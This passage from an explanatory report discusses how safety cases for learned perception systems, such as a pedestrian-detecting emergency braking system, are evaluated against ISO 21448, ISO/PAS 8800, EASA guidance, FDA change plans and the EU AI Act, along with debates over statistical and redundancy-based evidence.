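| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
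| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The model met its target for false detections only with the check, which cut them to about one-fourteenth but made misses about 17 times as common. The team accepted this because both rates were within their targets. A 7% limit on misses would be hard to defend for a car without an attentive driver.

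The third target shows why outsiders need to see the whole safety case. The written requirement allowed two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the results used a limit of 3%. The finished system had two or more misses in 2.3% of sequences, so it meets the limit used in the results but not the written requirement. Either limit may be a mistake, and readers can see the mismatch only because Borg and colleagues published everything.

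The team also looked at results for separate groups. The system missed fewer than 1% of children within 50 metres, although the team had excluded children from the earlier test images. It missed about 22% of partly hidden pedestrians, compared with 16% without the check.

They then tested the whole system. In all 25 planned scenarios with a pedestrian, it started to brake at the first possible moment, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. Braking barely slowed the car before the collision, which even perfect recognition could not have prevented.

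The system never braked for a harmless object in these tests, but the harmless objects were all simple shapes such as cones and spheres. A statue or a large dog would have been a harder test, because detectors of unfamiliar objects have most trouble with those that resemble familiar ones. A simulator contains only the objects people add to it, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their harmless objects had little variety. The method called for 34 separate pieces of evidence even for this one function on an empty road.

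### Road vehicles and aircraft

In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 21448, a car safety standard for dangers that can arise even when a system works as built, such as a classifier mistaking a pedestrian for a road sign. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor. Borg and colleagues describe the ISO 21448 process as a loop in which developers list the situations that could make the system behave dangerously, test them, search for situations they had not thought of, and change the system until the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

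ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, deals with AI in mass-produced vehicles. It covers safety requirements, data quality, design measures that limit failures, testing, and the evidence for an overall safety argument. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement than a full international standard, and by February 2026 ISO had marked it for revision. It sets out a process, but each company still has to decide how much evidence is enough and defend that decision.

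The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts aviation AI into four levels by how much it leaves to people, from gathering information without any link to decisions (level 0) to automation with little or no human intervention (level 3). Applicants should expect to state what the system is for and what it must not be used for, show that the data are representative, test it under unusual conditions, and detect declining performance after release. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and asks whether the person's role is realistic in an emergency.

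None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not yet responded to the comments in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. EASA's guidance on level 3 is also a draft and was open for comment until August 2026.

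### Medical updates and the EU's AI Act

Retraining a medical image classifier can improve it but also invalidate the evidence behind its approval. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes in advance. The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their benefits and risks. For instance, a company could get approval to retrain a classifier of skin images on pictures from new cameras, as long as each version passes the agreed tests. Changes outside the plan may still need a new review.

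The EU's AI Act applies across industries. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust to an appropriate level throughout their use, but the Act sets no minimum accuracy. Each system's instructions must state how accurate it is and how the provider measured this. High-risk systems must also withstand errors and, where relevant, adversarial examples. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives safety components in transport and in robot-assisted surgery as examples of high-risk uses.

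These duties were to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them. According to Leaseurope, an association of leasing companies, they now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products. For cars and aircraft, lawmakers have to write the Act's requirements into the separate rules for those products. EASA's proposal is part of that work.

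Machinery now belongs to this group too. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026) object that workers could lack clear protection until the European Commission transfers the safeguards, for which its deadline is August 2028. They imagine a forklift whose camera system fails to recognise a person, so the emergency brake does not engage, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

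### Can learned recognition meet the standards for critical software?

Some safety engineers doubt that any of this evidence can be enough for the most dangerous uses. In large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should generally happen less than once per billion flight hours. By the 3 ÷ n rule, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

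Conventional software can't pass such a test either, so engineers rely on different evidence. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and check that the code does nothing else. A neural network has no line of code for "pedestrian" that a reviewer could inspect. EASA accepts that the behaviour of learned systems may be hard to describe fully in this way. Underspecification makes verification harder, since a second model from the same training process can behave differently.

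One reply is that, with redundancy, the model doesn't have to reach such a level alone. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle only once in a million. But if a tenth of the camera's misses happen in conditions where the radar also fails, the combined rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse. Relying on redundancy therefore requires evidence that the parts fail for different reasons.

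Running the same model on several images of a scene catches fewer errors than independent checks would. With the check for unfamiliar pictures, the braking system of Borg and colleagues missed pedestrians in about 2% of images where the pedestrian was within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, fewer than 0.4% of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The measured share was 2.3%, about six times as high, because when the system misses a pedestrian in one image, it is likely to miss the same pedestrian in the next.

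Others answer that the right comparison is with people. With human drivers, there are 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, or roughly 270 per billion hours at 25 miles per hour. If driverless cars had to meet aviation's level of safety, a system that saves lives could be kept off the road. This is a good argument where people do the same job and their errors are on record, as in driving and mammogram reading. But the human benchmark changes over time. The US death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and safer car designs account for much of the fall since then.

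Field data can eventually show whether a system performs better than people, but the public bears the risk while the data accumulate. Kalra and Paddock therefore proposed pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. A developer might start on a few roads at low speed, with a fallback for each known failure, and expand only when the record supports it. This approach works for failures frequent enough to appear in a pilot and mild enough to tolerate there, but it gives little assurance about a failure that is likely to occur once in a billion hours and would kill everyone on board.
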